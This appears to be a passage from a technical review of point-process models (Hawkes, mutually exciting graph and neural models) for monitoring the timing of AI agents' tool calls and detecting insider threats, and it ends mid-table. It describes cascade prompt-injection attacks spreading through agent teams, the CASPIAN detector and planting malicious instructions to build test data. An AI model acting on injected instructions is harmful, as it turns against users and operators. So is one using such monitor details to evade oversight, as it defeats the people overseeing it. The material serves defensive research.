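In a plain Hawkes process, an event can only raise the intensity, but an agent's action often lowers it. An agent that makes one call at a time cannot make another until the current one returns and the language model has written the next request. With the exponential kernel, the intensity is highest immediately after a call, when the agent cannot make another.

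In the three-call example, the model gives a 19% chance of another call within ten seconds of the last. If the tool and the language model together take at least ten seconds, the true chance is zero. A kernel that starts low and peaks later, such as one shaped like a gamma distribution, would describe the delay better, but the background rate and the influence of earlier calls would still keep the intensity above zero during those ten seconds.

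A Wold process may suit such an agent better, because its intensity depends only on the time since the last event. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes how an agent's software sends the next request as soon as it has processed the current response. The time of the next call thus depends mainly on when the current one returns, not on how many calls came before. The intensity would have to be low just after an event and rise later, but the Wold models of Price-Williams and Heard only allow it to fall.

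Some actions end a run of calls. In *SWE-chat*, for example, the call a coding agent uses to present a finished plan to the user makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent stops and answers. A marked Hawkes process can learn that this call triggers nothing, but it cannot cancel the influence of earlier calls. If the agent in the three-call example finishes its task at 1 minute, the expected number of triggered calls still to come is about 1.2 under the model, and the probability that none will follow is only 31%. The silence after a completed task will therefore look somewhat unusual.

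Statisticians have extended the model to include suppression, or inhibition, although most work on Hawkes processes leaves it out. An event can have a negative influence, and the intensity is set to zero whenever the total would fall below it:

$$\lambda(t) = \max\Big(0,\; \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta(t - t_i)}\Big)$$

With a negative $\alpha$, each event makes another less likely for a while, so the gaps between events are more regular. The process can no longer be described as family trees, since an event cannot have a negative number of offspring. The likelihood is also harder to calculate, because the integral must exclude periods when the intensity is zero. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Hawkes Processes with self-excitation or inhibition* (Bonnet, Martinez Herrera and Sangnier, 2021) gives a formula for the moments when the intensity becomes positive again, which makes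 an exact calculation possible for a single type of event.

*Inference of multivariate exponential Hawkes processes with inhibition* (2022) extends exact estimation to several event types, which can excite or suppress one another. For example, an edit could raise the rate of test runs, while a finished plan could lower the rate of every other call. The method also selects which pairs of types interact, so the model doesn't have to include an influence for every pair.

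## Modeling many agents, tools and machines together

A company with 200 agents and 80 tools has 16,000 possible agent-tool pairs. A separate three-parameter Hawkes process for each pair would need 48,000 parameters, and most pairs would have too few events to estimate them. A pair with no past events would have no usable model, yet an agent's first call to a tool is often the event that a security team most wants to judge. Intruders in a computer network tend to move from machine to machine in search of better access, which creates connections between machines that had not connected before.

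### The mutually exciting graph model

Sanna Passino and Heard (2021), in *Mutually exciting point process graphs for modelling dynamic networks*, proposed a model with parameters for the nodes of a network instead of its links. A node can be a person, a machine, an agent or a tool. A link is a pair of nodes in which one, the source, contacts the other, the destination. The intensity of events on the link from source $i$ to destination $j$ is a sum of three terms:

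$$\lambda_{ij}(t) = \alpha_i(t) + \beta_j(t) + \gamma_{ij}(t)$$

| Term | Meaning when an agent calls a tool | Rises after |
|---|---|---|
| Source, $\alpha_i(t)$ | How active the agent is | Any call by this agent |
| Destination, $\beta_j(t)$ | How much all agents use the tool | Any call to this tool |
| Interaction, $\gamma_{ij}(t)$ | How well the agent and the tool match | A call by this agent to this tool |

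Each term has a constant background rate and a part that jumps after an event and then decays exponentially. The background rate of the interaction term comes from two short lists of $d$ numbers, one belonging to the source and one to the destination:

$$\gamma_i^\top \gamma'_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} \gamma_{i\ell}\,\gamma'_{j\ell}$$

The rate is high when both lists have large numbers in the same positions. The fitting program sets the numbers, and the positions have no predefined meaning, though one might come to represent programming and another finance. Products of other lists of this kind determine how strongly a call on the link excites further calls and how fast this effect fades. With lists of length five, each agent or tool has 18 parameters, so the model for the company in the example has about 5,000 parameters instead of 48,000.

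The analyst also chooses whether each term has a constant rate, depends only on the last event, or depends on all earlier events, as in a full Hawkes process.

### How a first call gets an intensity

Suppose neither a coding agent nor a finance agent has ever queried the payroll database. Each agent has a background source rate of 0.0005 calls per hour, and the database has a background destination rate of 0.0005. The lists are (0.8, 0) for the coding agent, (0.1, 0.5) for the finance agent and (0, 0.2) for the database.

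| | Coding agent | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source + destination | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Interaction | 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Intensity per hour | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Chance of a first call within 40 hours | 4% | 98% |

A first database query would be expected from the finance agent but surprising from the coding agent. The difference comes entirely from these two agents' calls to other tools and from other agents' calls to the database.

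When the coding agent is in a burst of activity, its source term rises for every tool at once, including the payroll database. The agent's first query to that database then looks less unusual than it would in a quiet hour. This is a drawback because an agent that an attacker has taken over may be very busy.

The score also depends on when the wait for the first call begins. The standard estimate sets the start of a link at its first event, but then the first event always gets the same extreme score, which carries no information. Treating every pair as possible from the beginning avoids this. A company that controls its agents' permissions could instead measure the wait from when it allows an agent to use a tool.

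### The Enron emails

Sanna Passino and Heard tested the model on emails between 184 Enron employees. They fitted it to 30,704 emails sent before December 2001 and tested it on the 3,723 that followed. The test emails used 811 links, 287 of which did not appear in the training data.

For each email, they calculated the model's probability of a gap at least as long as the one observed on that link. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov score, which Price-Williams and Heard also used, is the largest departure from an even spread, so 0 is again a perfect fit.

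The table shows scores for different versions of the interaction term with lists of length five, where the source and destination terms depend on all earlier events.

| Interaction term | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.459 | 0.276 |
| Constant rate | 0.394 | 0.280 |
| Depends on the last event | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| Depends on all earlier events | 0.155 | 0.215 |

The training score of 0.0152 was the best of all versions. The best test score, 0.0800, came from the same form with lists of length ten. So on a link, the time since the last email predicted the next one better than the full Hawkes form did. Sanna Passino and Heard infer that people answer several emails in one sitting and don't necessarily reply as soon as each one arrives. Part of the Hawkes form's disadvantage may come from the fitting, because longer lists sometimes gave it a worse training fit even though they can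 reproduce anything that shorter lists can.

The test scores are several times worse than the best training score. Overfitting is one possible reason. Another is Enron's bankruptcy filing on December 2, 2001, a day after the test period began, which probably changed who wrote to whom.

The best scores also depend on limiting the possible links to those that occur somewhere in the data, which a live monitor would not know in advance. When every pair was possible from the start, the best test score was 0.0924.

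Even this is weak evidence of how well the model handles first-seen links. The first emails on the 287 new links make up 7.7% of the test emails. A model that fitted all other emails perfectly but gave each of these first emails the most extreme value would still score 0.077. A model could therefore score 0.08 or 0.09 while failing completely on new links, and Sanna Passino and Heard do not report a separate score for them.

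### The Imperial College network

The second dataset more closely resembles a network of agents and tools, because its sources and destinations are different kinds of node. It contains nearly two million connections from 173 computers in Imperial College London's mathematics department to 6,083 internet servers over three weeks in early 2020. Sanna Passino and Heard trained the model on the first two weeks and tested it on the third, in which 40,586 of the 70,408 links were new.

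The best version scored 0.0728 in training and 0.0738 in the test (lower is better), so it fit the new week about as well as the old ones. All three of its terms depended only on the last event. The full Hawkes form came close, with a best test score of 0.0794. Self-excitation on the link itself was essential, since versions without it scored about 0.65 or worse in the test, no matter how they modeled the sources and destinations.

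Sanna Passino and Heard removed automated traffic by keeping only links with more than 99% of their connections between 7 a.m. and midnight, but a monitor for agent logs has to model automated activity. The model also fit busy links better than quiet ones, which is a drawback when quiet or new links matter most. Neither dataset has labeled attacks, so these tests, too, measure fit rather than detection.

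The model also needs every node to be present in the training data. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a single task may launch several new sub-agents. Sanna Passino and Heard suggest grouping similar nodes and giving a new node the average parameters of its group. For agents, the group could be all sub-agents with the same role. *A General Marked Point Process Framework For Self-Exciting Network Evolution* (2025) instead treats the arrivals of both nodes and links as events.

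### When one agent's action triggers another's

In the mutually exciting graph, a message from agent A to agent B makes further messages from A and further messages to B more likely. It does not make B more likely to send anything. A model of work passing through a team needs this last effect, which a multivariate Hawkes process provides. If $a_i$ is the agent that acted at time $t_i$, the intensity of agent $k$ is

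$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k + \sum_{t_i < t} n_{a_i \to k}\, \beta\, e^{-\beta(t - t_i)}$$

Here $n_{j \to k}$ is the average number of actions by agent $k$ that one action by agent $j$ directly triggers. These numbers form a matrix whose spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) serves as the branching ratio. Cascades die out when the spectral radius is below 1.

Suppose each action by a planning agent triggers four actions by a worker, and each worker action triggers 0.2 planner actions on average. Each planner action then leads to 0.8 more through the worker. The spectral radius is $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$, which is below 1, so activity fades. If the worker reports back slightly more often, so that each of its actions triggers 0.3 planner actions, each planner action leads to 1.2 more and activity grows without limit. Neither agent triggers its own actions directly, so a monitor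 that modeled only direct self-excitation would miss the cause of the growth.

In *HawkesLLM*, Deng, Ye and Xie (2026) fitted this process to the timing of news articles from five types of outlet, then used it in a simulation to select which outlet writes next and which earlier texts appear in its prompt. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the process to harmful events, such as a successful jailbreak that spreads through a shared tool. It separately models shocks that hit all agents at once, such as a corrupted software component they all depend on. Isolating the first affected agent can stop contagion but does nothing about a shared shock.

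Data on how real agents respond to each other come from Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) analyzed about 223,000 comments from its first week. Most comments never received a direct reply, but those that did usually got it within seconds. In a Hawkes process, this would mean a low branching ratio and a fast decay. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the rate of comments on a post fell more slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/t$, much as on Twitter. The two papers measure different things, but together they suggest that a single exponential kernel would fit agents' interactions poorly.

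### Tracing an attack through a team of agents

In a cascade attack, a malicious instruction enters through one agent and spreads to others through messages, shared memory or tool results. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such attacks. The detector estimates a similar matrix of influence, though it does not use a point process and counts turns of interaction instead of clock time. One agent's influence on another is how much its activity improves predictions of the other's behavior over those based on the other's own history alone. The detector raises an alarm when total influence grows, the two strongest patterns in the matrix become closer in strength, and further checks confirm a spreading attack.

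They tested it on 727 scenarios in four agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4. The AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the framework and type of attack, and recall was 72–89% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Using only the messages between agents reduced the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.81, so a monitor for a team of agents also needs records of tools and memory. About three quarters of the scenarios were attacks, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

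Finding the source of an attack was harder than detecting the attack. The detector correctly identified the agent where the attack entered in 73–86% of cascades. It correctly identified all three agents (the entry point, the agent that amplified the attack most and the one that passed it on) in only 33–51%.

### Influence and causation

Venkatesh and colleagues describe influence as causal but define it as predictive. A Hawkes process fitted to a team's log also shows only predictive influence, which may not be causal. If two agents start work whenever a ticket arrives and one is always a few seconds slower, the faster one will seem to trigger the slower. Eziz likewise warns that the reply pattern on Moltbook could have come from the platform's ranking of posts, limits on posting or scheduled runs.

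*Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) proves that an analyst can recover which pairs of nodes excite each other even when background rates change over time. However, the result does not identify the direction of influence, and it assumes an observation time of $\log^{100}(n)$ for $n$ nodes. For ten agents this is more than $10^{36}$ time units, so the result shows that recovery is possible in principle but does not provide a practical method.

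In *Prior-Driven Multi-Scale Causal Discovery in Topological Event Sequences for Anomaly Tracing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method for finding which types of alarm in telephone networks lead to which others, so that operators can trace a failure or attack to its origin. The method uses Granger causality, in which one type of event causes another if the first's history improves predictions of the second. It fits a Hawkes process in which an alarm can affect only devices within two steps in the network. It estimates one matrix for fast influence and one for slow influence, and a fixed time threshold separates fast from slow. Penalties favor few causal links, similar fast and slow matrices, and no causal loops.

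On simulated alarms, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) reached 0.97. On three real networks, the results were much weaker.

| Network | Alarm types | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from linking every type to every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless | 18 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Microwave 1 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Microwave 2 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

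The last column is calculated from the number of true links in each network. On both microwave networks, the method did barely better than declaring that every type of alarm causes every other. It still had the highest F1 of the eight methods that Tian and colleagues compared, so the weak results are due more to the problem and the data than to the method.

The method would have trouble with agents because it rules out causal loops, and agents work in loops, such as editing, testing and editing again. In the simulations, its F1 score also fell from 0.91 to 0.33 as the time steps became longer, so agent logs that record only whole seconds, like Elastic's, may cause the same problem.

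For agents, much of this inference may be unnecessary, because a log that records which agent delegated a task to which sub-agent directly shows what triggered what. Statistical inference is more useful for events that the log does not link, such as one agent writing a file and another reading it an hour later. An analyst who suspects such a link can also test it by rerunning the second agent without the file.

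### Detecting hidden coordination

Influence can help find accounts or agents that secretly work together, even without a causal interpretation. In *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 US election. Their data contained 312 of these accounts and 1,713 normal ones. The model received only account identifiers and times, with each sequence containing a post and the reactions to it. It combined a neural point process with a method that groups accounts by the similarity of their learned parameters.

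| | AUROC without labels | AUROC with some labeled accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkes process | 0.694 | 0.925 |
| Neural model with grouping | 0.935 | 0.926 |

Without labels, the neural model did far better than a plain Hawkes process. Once a classifier could learn from some known accounts, features from the Hawkes process worked equally well by this measure, so the timing data evidently contained the signal in both cases. Influence was strongest between pairs of coordinated accounts, and it faded faster than between normal accounts.

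Sharma and colleagues then applied the model to about 119,000 accounts that discussed COVID-19. Nobody knew which of these accounts were coordinated. Twitter had suspended about 12% of the accounts in the two suspicious groups, compared with 7.5% overall. This is weak evidence that these groups were coordinated, since Twitter also suspends accounts for other reasons, such as spam. Many accounts post too rarely for a neural model to learn much about them, so *VigDet* (Zhang, Sharma and Liu, 2021) adds prior knowledge about how coordinated accounts behave.

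The same approach could help find agents that coordinate through a shared file or ticket, if each sequence held all the actions on that file or ticket. This is difficult because ordinary agents already behave alike. Members of a team coordinate by design, and copies of one agent on the same schedule act at the same times without communicating. The monitor would need information about which agents belong together, so that it could check for strong influence between those that don't.

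## Neural models of event sequences and their record on insider threats

A Hawkes process adds up the separate influences of past events, so it represents combinations of events poorly. Suppose an agent sends an email only after it has both edited a script and tested it. A Hawkes process can raise the rate of emails after each of these events, but then an edit alone also makes an email more likely. A neural point process can learn the combination because a neural network computes the intensity, or the distribution of the time until the next event, from the whole history. However, the network's parameters can't be interpreted individually, so the analyst loses the branching ratios and triggering probabilities.

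### From a history to a prediction

*On the Predictive Accuracy of Neural Temporal Point Process Models* (Bosser and Ben Taieb, 2023) divides these models into three parts. An event encoder turns each event into a list of numbers. It can use the time since the previous event directly or take its logarithm, and it looks up the mark in a table learned during training. A history encoder condenses the lists for all events so far into a single list, $h$. A decoder uses $h$ to produce a distribution for the time and mark of the next event.

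In the invented log of the invoice repair, the second test run begins at 81.9 seconds. The decoder might then assign the next gap an 80% chance of coming from an ordinary test run, with a median of 50 seconds, and a 20% chance of including a wait for human approval, with a median of 180 seconds. If each group follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8 respectively on that scale, a gap of 187.5 seconds or more would have a probability of about 10%, compared with 0.8% under the Poisson model.

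The gap also helps predict the mark. Suppose emails make up half of the calls that follow an approval and none of the others. Without knowledge of the gap, the probability of an email is 10%. After a gap of 187.5 seconds, there is an 84% chance that the agent was waiting for approval, so the probability of an email rises to 42%. Some neural models simplify the calculations by assuming that the mark does not depend on the gap given the history, which would leave the probability at 10%.

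Training uses the same likelihood as for a Hawkes process, written event by event:

$$\ell = \sum_i \big[\log f(g_i \mid h_i) + \log p(m_i \mid g_i, h_i)\big]$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap before event $i$, $m_i$ is its mark and $h_i$ is the encoded history before it. The first term measures how well the model predicted the event's time, and the second measures how well it predicted the mark. A further term covers the period without events after the last one. Training adjusts all three parts together in many small steps that increase the sum.

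### The main forms

Du and colleagues introduced the recurrent form in 2016. Its network keeps a running summary of the history and updates it at every event. In the neural Hawkes process, which Mei and Eisner published in 2017, the summary also changes between events. Transformer versions, which followed in 2020, compare each event directly with all earlier ones, using the same mechanism as language models.

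Most of these models output an intensity that has no simple integral, so training has to approximate the integral in the likelihood. *Fully Neural Network based Model for General Temporal Point Processes* (2019) avoids this by using a network that outputs the integral, which is then differentiated to get the intensity. This model did much better than one with a piecewise constant intensity, particularly when gaps between events varied widely and the intensity changed quickly after an event, as in agent logs. In 2020, Shchur, Biloš and Günnemann proposed modeling the distribution of the gap directly, with a mixture like the one in the example.

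It is hard to tell which of these ideas helped because new models often change several parts at once, as Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Neural Temporal Point Processes*.

### Neural models against simpler ones

Many papers have reported that neural models predict events much better than Hawkes processes. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle, 2026) argues that most of the reported advantage came from comparing against weak baselines. The Hawkes processes in earlier comparisons had a constant background rate and an exponential kernel, and one popular benchmark didn't fit the decay rate. Mehrtens and colleagues let the background rate and kernels take almost any shape by building them from short, connected straight lines with fitted heights. They also tested versions with inhibition.

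The table shows the average log-likelihood per event on new data, summing the time and type terms. Higher is better, and a difference of 0.1 means the better model makes each observed event about 1.1 times as probable on average.

| Data | Basic Hawkes | Best Hawkes | Transformer Hawkes (2020) | Best neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Stack Overflow | −2.38 | −2.32 | −2.39 | −2.32 |
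| Retweets | −4.21 | −2.09 | −4.19 | −2.64 |
| Amazon reviews | −2.13 | −0.12 | −2.30 | 0.65 |
| Taobao shopping | 1.19 | 1.27 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Disease histories | −12.51 | −12.28 | −12.80 | −12.21 |
| Intensive care | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.90 | 1.66 |

The best Hawkes process beat the 2020 transformer on all seven datasets. The best neural model had a large lead only on the Amazon and intensive care data. It also used a transformer, but its intensity was as flexible as that of the new Hawkes processes. In both Hawkes and neural models, the extra flexibility improved predictions of when the next event would come but barely improved predictions of its type.

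The taxi data are an exception because pick-ups and drop-offs strictly alternate. Models without inhibition cannot represent this alternation and predicted event types much worse. Agents that alternate between editing and testing follow a similar but less strict pattern.

In the intensive care data, the neural models' advantage came mostly from events recorded in the same minute as the previous event, which were 42% of all events. For the other events, both kinds of model predicted event types about equally well, and the Hawkes process predicted timing better. An agent's parallel calls also produce groups of nearly simultaneous events, so a neural model might have a similar advantage there. But coarse timestamps can inflate the scores. If all times are whole seconds, a flexible model can put a very narrow peak of probability density at each second and raise its likelihood without limit. This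 accounted for much of the difference in timing scores on the retweet data. Logs like Elastic's could inflate scores in the same way.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend starting with a flexible, well-tuned Hawkes process and moving to a neural model only if the data have structure that pairs of events cannot explain. An earlier comparison by Bosser and Ben Taieb on 15 real datasets partly supports this advice. Neural models often did about as well with only the most recent events as with the full history. Their probabilities for the time to the next event were mostly reliable, but their mark probabilities were less reliable than those of classical models. A monitor that used such mark probabilities to flag every action rated below 1% would have a false-positive rate that its operator did not expect.

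Like the tests of Hawkes processes on network traffic, these comparisons measure prediction, not the detection of attacks.

### Log models that ignore time

Much of the security research on logs uses simpler sequence models, which predict only the next type of action. DeepLog, a common baseline, uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences. It flags a log entry if the network gave it a low probability. DeepLog would process the invented log as "read, read, search, edit, shell" and so on, without the times, so it would treat the invoice repair the same way whether it took four seconds or four days.

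The model in *LAN* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines each type of action with one of 24 hourly slots, so it can distinguish copying a file at 3 a.m. from copying it at 3 p.m., but not fifty copies in one minute from fifty spread over the hour. It also compares each action with similar ones by other employees. Its AUROC was 0.94 on each of two versions of a standard insider threat dataset, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 for DeepLog. However, it was trained partly on labeled attacks, and at the threshold Cai and colleagues chose for the larger dataset, it still flagged 8.7% of normal actions.

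Other research focuses on the text of log entries. Older methods reduce each message to a fixed template, and software updates can change the templates. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers that instead use language models, which can match messages that have the same meaning but different wording. This can improve the marks in an event model, but it does not change how the model handles time.

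### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely publish records of what their employees do, so most research on insider threats uses synthetic logs. The standard source is the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which Glasser and Lindauer described in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). It simulates about 500 days of logins, emails, web visits, file transfers and use of removable drives at a large organization. A few of the simulated employees follow attack scenarios. In one, an employee who has never worked late starts logging in after hours and uploads data to WikiLeaks. In another, a member of a group hit by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox.

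The versions differ greatly in difficulty.

| Version | Employees | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 |

Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half used version 4.2, and less than a quarter used version 6.2. They argue that results on version 4.2, which is easier, overstate what the methods can do in practice. They also conclude that the choice of features, such as daily counts of file accesses, matters more than model complexity, and that well-tuned ensembles of decision trees often match neural networks.

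Glasser and Lindauer warn that synthetic data are realistic only in the respects that their makers designed and tested. They had no comparable real logs, so they set most parameters ad hoc. They designed some of the timing. For example, an employee's job satisfaction affects punctuality, and so the times of logins and logouts. A detector that uses these times may be recovering a rule that they wrote into the simulation.

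### A two-level model of employees' sessions

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Insider Threat Detection via Hierarchical Neural Temporal Point Processes*, applied a neural point process to version 6.2 of the CERT insider threat dataset. An employee's actions follow each other within a working session, from login to logout, while sessions are often hours apart, so the model has two levels. At the lower level, one LSTM processes the employee's previous session, and another uses the result to predict the actions in the next session and the gaps between them. At the upper level, a third LSTM predicts when the next session will start and how long it will last. Its input comes from the lower level, so its predictions also depend on what the employee did. For an agent, the corresponding levels would be calls within a task and tasks within a week.

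After an event at time $t_j$, the intensity in this model is

$$\lambda(t) = \exp\big(v^\top h_j + u\,(t - t_j) + b\big)$$

The exponential function keeps the intensity positive. The history $h_j$ affects only the intensity's level, while the single number $u$ determines whether it rises or falls with time and how fast. The model therefore cannot represent an intensity that first rises and then falls, as it does for an agent making one call at a time.

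Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on normal behavior, using 1,039,805 sessions from 2,000 employees. The test set had 142,600 sessions, including 68 malicious ones by five insiders. For each session, they compared the model's prediction with what the employee did and calculated four partial scores. The score for action types is based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of items two sequences share. The other three scores are differences in time.

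| Score | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Action types | Predicted and actual sequences of actions | Highest of the four |
| Gaps between actions | Average error per gap | 0.30 |
| Session length | Error in the length | 0.69 |
| Time between sessions | Error in the interval | 0.71 |
| Combined, without gaps | Sum of the other three | 0.90 |

Yuan and colleagues say the gap score failed because the gaps between actions in the dataset were drawn at random. The two timing scores that worked are based on when sessions start and end, and Glasser and Lindauer had made job satisfaction affect those times.

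However, random gaps would explain an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0.30. An AUROC of 0.30 means that malicious sessions usually got lower gap scores than normal ones, possibly because the score is an average error in time, so a session with no long gaps tends to score low. A detector based on probabilities would be less sensitive to the length of a gap.

The combined result of 0.90 is probably too optimistic. The total is a weighted sum of the four scores, and Yuan and colleagues set the weights after seeing how well each score detected the attacks, giving the gap score a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1. A company without known attacks could not choose weights this way. The weights also depend on arbitrary units, since the type score lies between 0 and 1 while the others are lengths of time. With only five insiders, the result may also depend heavily on the habits of one or two people.

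The comparison with simpler methods is also incomplete. The two baselines, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, received only the number of actions of each type in a session. They did almost as well as the neural model when it used only the types. Most of the model's advantage thus came from session lengths and the intervals between sessions, and a simple method that was also given these two numbers might have done as well. Even the type score contains some timing information, because logins during working hours, after hours and on weekends count as different types.

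Predicting a whole session in advance is difficult. In *HoTPP Benchmark*, Karpukhin, Shipilov and Savchenko (2024) tested forecasts of many future events and found that modern point process models often did worse than simple statistical baselines. Most of the models' forecasts also had too little variety. A monitor can avoid forecasting whole sessions by predicting one action at a time and updating the history after each.

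### Gaps that came from real people

Because of the random gaps, Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on Wikipedia, where some users vandalize articles. The data covered about 770,000 edits by 17,105 vandals and the same number of normal users. They trained the model on half of the normal users and tested it on the other half and all the vandals. The data doesn't include logins or logouts, so they treated each user's day as a session, dropped days with fewer than five edits and used only the lower level of the model.

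| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gaps between edits | 0.91 |
| Edit types | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Here the gaps between edits were far more useful than the edit types, which is the best evidence in this work that timing alone can reveal bad behavior. Earlier research had found that vandals edit faster than other users, so the model may mainly have detected speed. Yuan and colleagues did not test a simple rule based on the average gap. The edit types recorded whether other users later reverted each edit, which a monitor would not know at the time of the edit. The score based on gaps alone doesn't have this problem.

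It is uncertain whether misbehaving agents would also stand out by their speed. Vandals act faster partly because careless edits take less thought, but an agent may take as long to write a harmful request as a harmless one. A harmful task might still have unusual timing if it involves different tools or longer reasoning.

### Adding up evidence over several days

Beadles and Cain (2026) treated time much more simply in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*. They divided each employee's log in version 5.2 of the CERT data into windows of 12 to 96 hours, split each window into intervals of one or two hours, and counted the actions of each kind in each interval.

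Most of these counts are zero, so an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it) would mainly learn to reproduce inactivity. Beadles and Cain gave the network two grids for each window, one showing whether each kind of action occurred (presence) and the other showing how often (magnitude). Magnitude errors count only where there was activity. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the presence and magnitude errors.

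The best weights and window size depended on how long the attack lasted. For the scenarios with short attacks (median lengths of 1.4 and 6 days), the best weights relied almost entirely on presence. For those with long attacks (medians of 55 and 75 days), magnitude also helped. The best window was 24 hours for short attacks, with an AUROC of 0.84, and 96 hours for long ones, with an AUROC of 0.90. An agent's bad behavior might last seconds or weeks, so a monitor with one fixed window would probably miss some of it.

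To detect attacks that last several days, they grouped the daily windows into six-day periods and combined the scores of the most anomalous days. Using the top two days gave an AUROC of 0.94, and using the top three gave 0.91. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.84 with two days, compared with about 0.13 for random guessing. They conclude that adding up evidence from a few windows is enough, without a complex temporal model.

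The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second, because Beadles and Cain did not run a sequence model for comparison. Their windows also omit the order of actions and the gaps within each interval. This does little harm on CERT data, because the gaps there are random. On a log with real gaps, the same method might discard useful information.

Some of the results are probably also too high. Beadles and Cain chose the weights of the window scores to maximize performance on the test data, as Yuan and colleagues had in effect done. They also trained the network mainly on the normal periods of employees who carried out attacks at other times, and a real company could not identify those employees in advance. When they added some normal windows from other employees, the area under the precision-recall curve for short attacks fell from 0.75 to 0.57.

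### Data for a neural model of agents

Glasser and Lindauer explain that synthetic logs can confirm that a detector finds the employees who use removable drives most often, but not that these employees are more likely to be malicious. Similarly, if a simulation makes attackers act twice as fast, a test on it can show whether the detector picks up the change in speed, but not whether real attackers speed up.

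More realistic simulations don't necessarily solve this. *Chimera* (2025) uses language model agents to play the employees of a company, some of them malicious. According to the project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on its logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT. The new logs are evidently harder for detectors, but their timing still comes from simulated employees. When Miao and colleagues had agents play email correspondents, the agents didn't reproduce the daily rhythm of the real archive.

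Researchers who study agents have an advantage here because they can record real activity. An agent in a test environment can use the same model and tools as one at work, so the times between its logged actions are realistic even if the task is invented. For attacks, they could start from the method in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, in which Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues scripted malicious activity and inserted it into the logs of real users. With agents, it would be better to plant a malicious instruction in a file or web page and let the agent act on it, so that the model produces both the harmful actions and the gaps between them. Scripted events inserted into a finished log would lack the effects of server load and a growing context, and a detector might learn to recognize signs of the insertion instead of the attack.

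The amount of normal data may be less of a problem. The five standard benchmarks that Mehrtens and colleagues used each have between 1,300 and 9,000 training sequences, and *TraceLab* falls within that range with 4,265 sessions. That is probably enough data to train one small model of coding agents in general, but not a separate model for every agent, task and software version.

Pretrained models could reduce the need for data. Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models*, trained one network on a large collection of simulated point processes. Given example sequences from a new source, the network estimates the intensity without further training. On common benchmarks, it matched models trained specifically for them. *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* (2026) applies a similar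 idea to records of business processes and directly predicts the next event's type and the time until it occurs. A company could use such a model for a new agent after a few sessions.

The test data should contain many independent attacks instead of 68 sessions by five people, and researchers should set the weights and thresholds using attacks left out of the final test. The log should record times to a fraction of a second and list tool time and approval time separately. Each attack should also have a matching normal run of the same task, with the same model version, tools and server load. Otherwise a detector could reach a high AUROC just because the attacks ran on a slower day.

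## Scoring how unusual a session is

A fitted model, whether Hawkes or neural, gives an intensity for every moment of a session. To rank sessions, a monitor has to condense these intensities into a score that is comparable between a two-minute session and a two-hour one. Many such scores start from rescaled gaps, which replace the time between consecutive events with the number of events the model predicts for that interval.

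### The time-rescaling theorem

The rescaled gap before event $i$ is the intensity integrated since the previous event:

$$w_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} \lambda(t)\,dt$$

If the model is right, these gaps are independent and follow a standard exponential distribution, so on the rescaled clock the events form a Poisson process with a rate of one. This result is called the time-rescaling theorem. Meyer and Papangelou established the general theorem around 1970, and *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis* (Brown, Barbieri and colleagues, 2001) gives a proof that needs only elementary probability.

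In a tiny step of length $\Delta$, the chance of no event is about $1 - \lambda\Delta$, or nearly $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. Multiplying these chances over all the steps in a gap gives $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the integrated intensity over the gap. A rescaled gap therefore exceeds $w$ with probability $e^{-w}$, whatever happened earlier in the session.

Suppose a fourth call comes three seconds after the third in the three-call Hawkes example (background rate 0.2 per minute, branching ratio 0.6, decay rate 1 per minute).

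| Time of call | Gap before it | Rescaled gap | Chance of a gap this short or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
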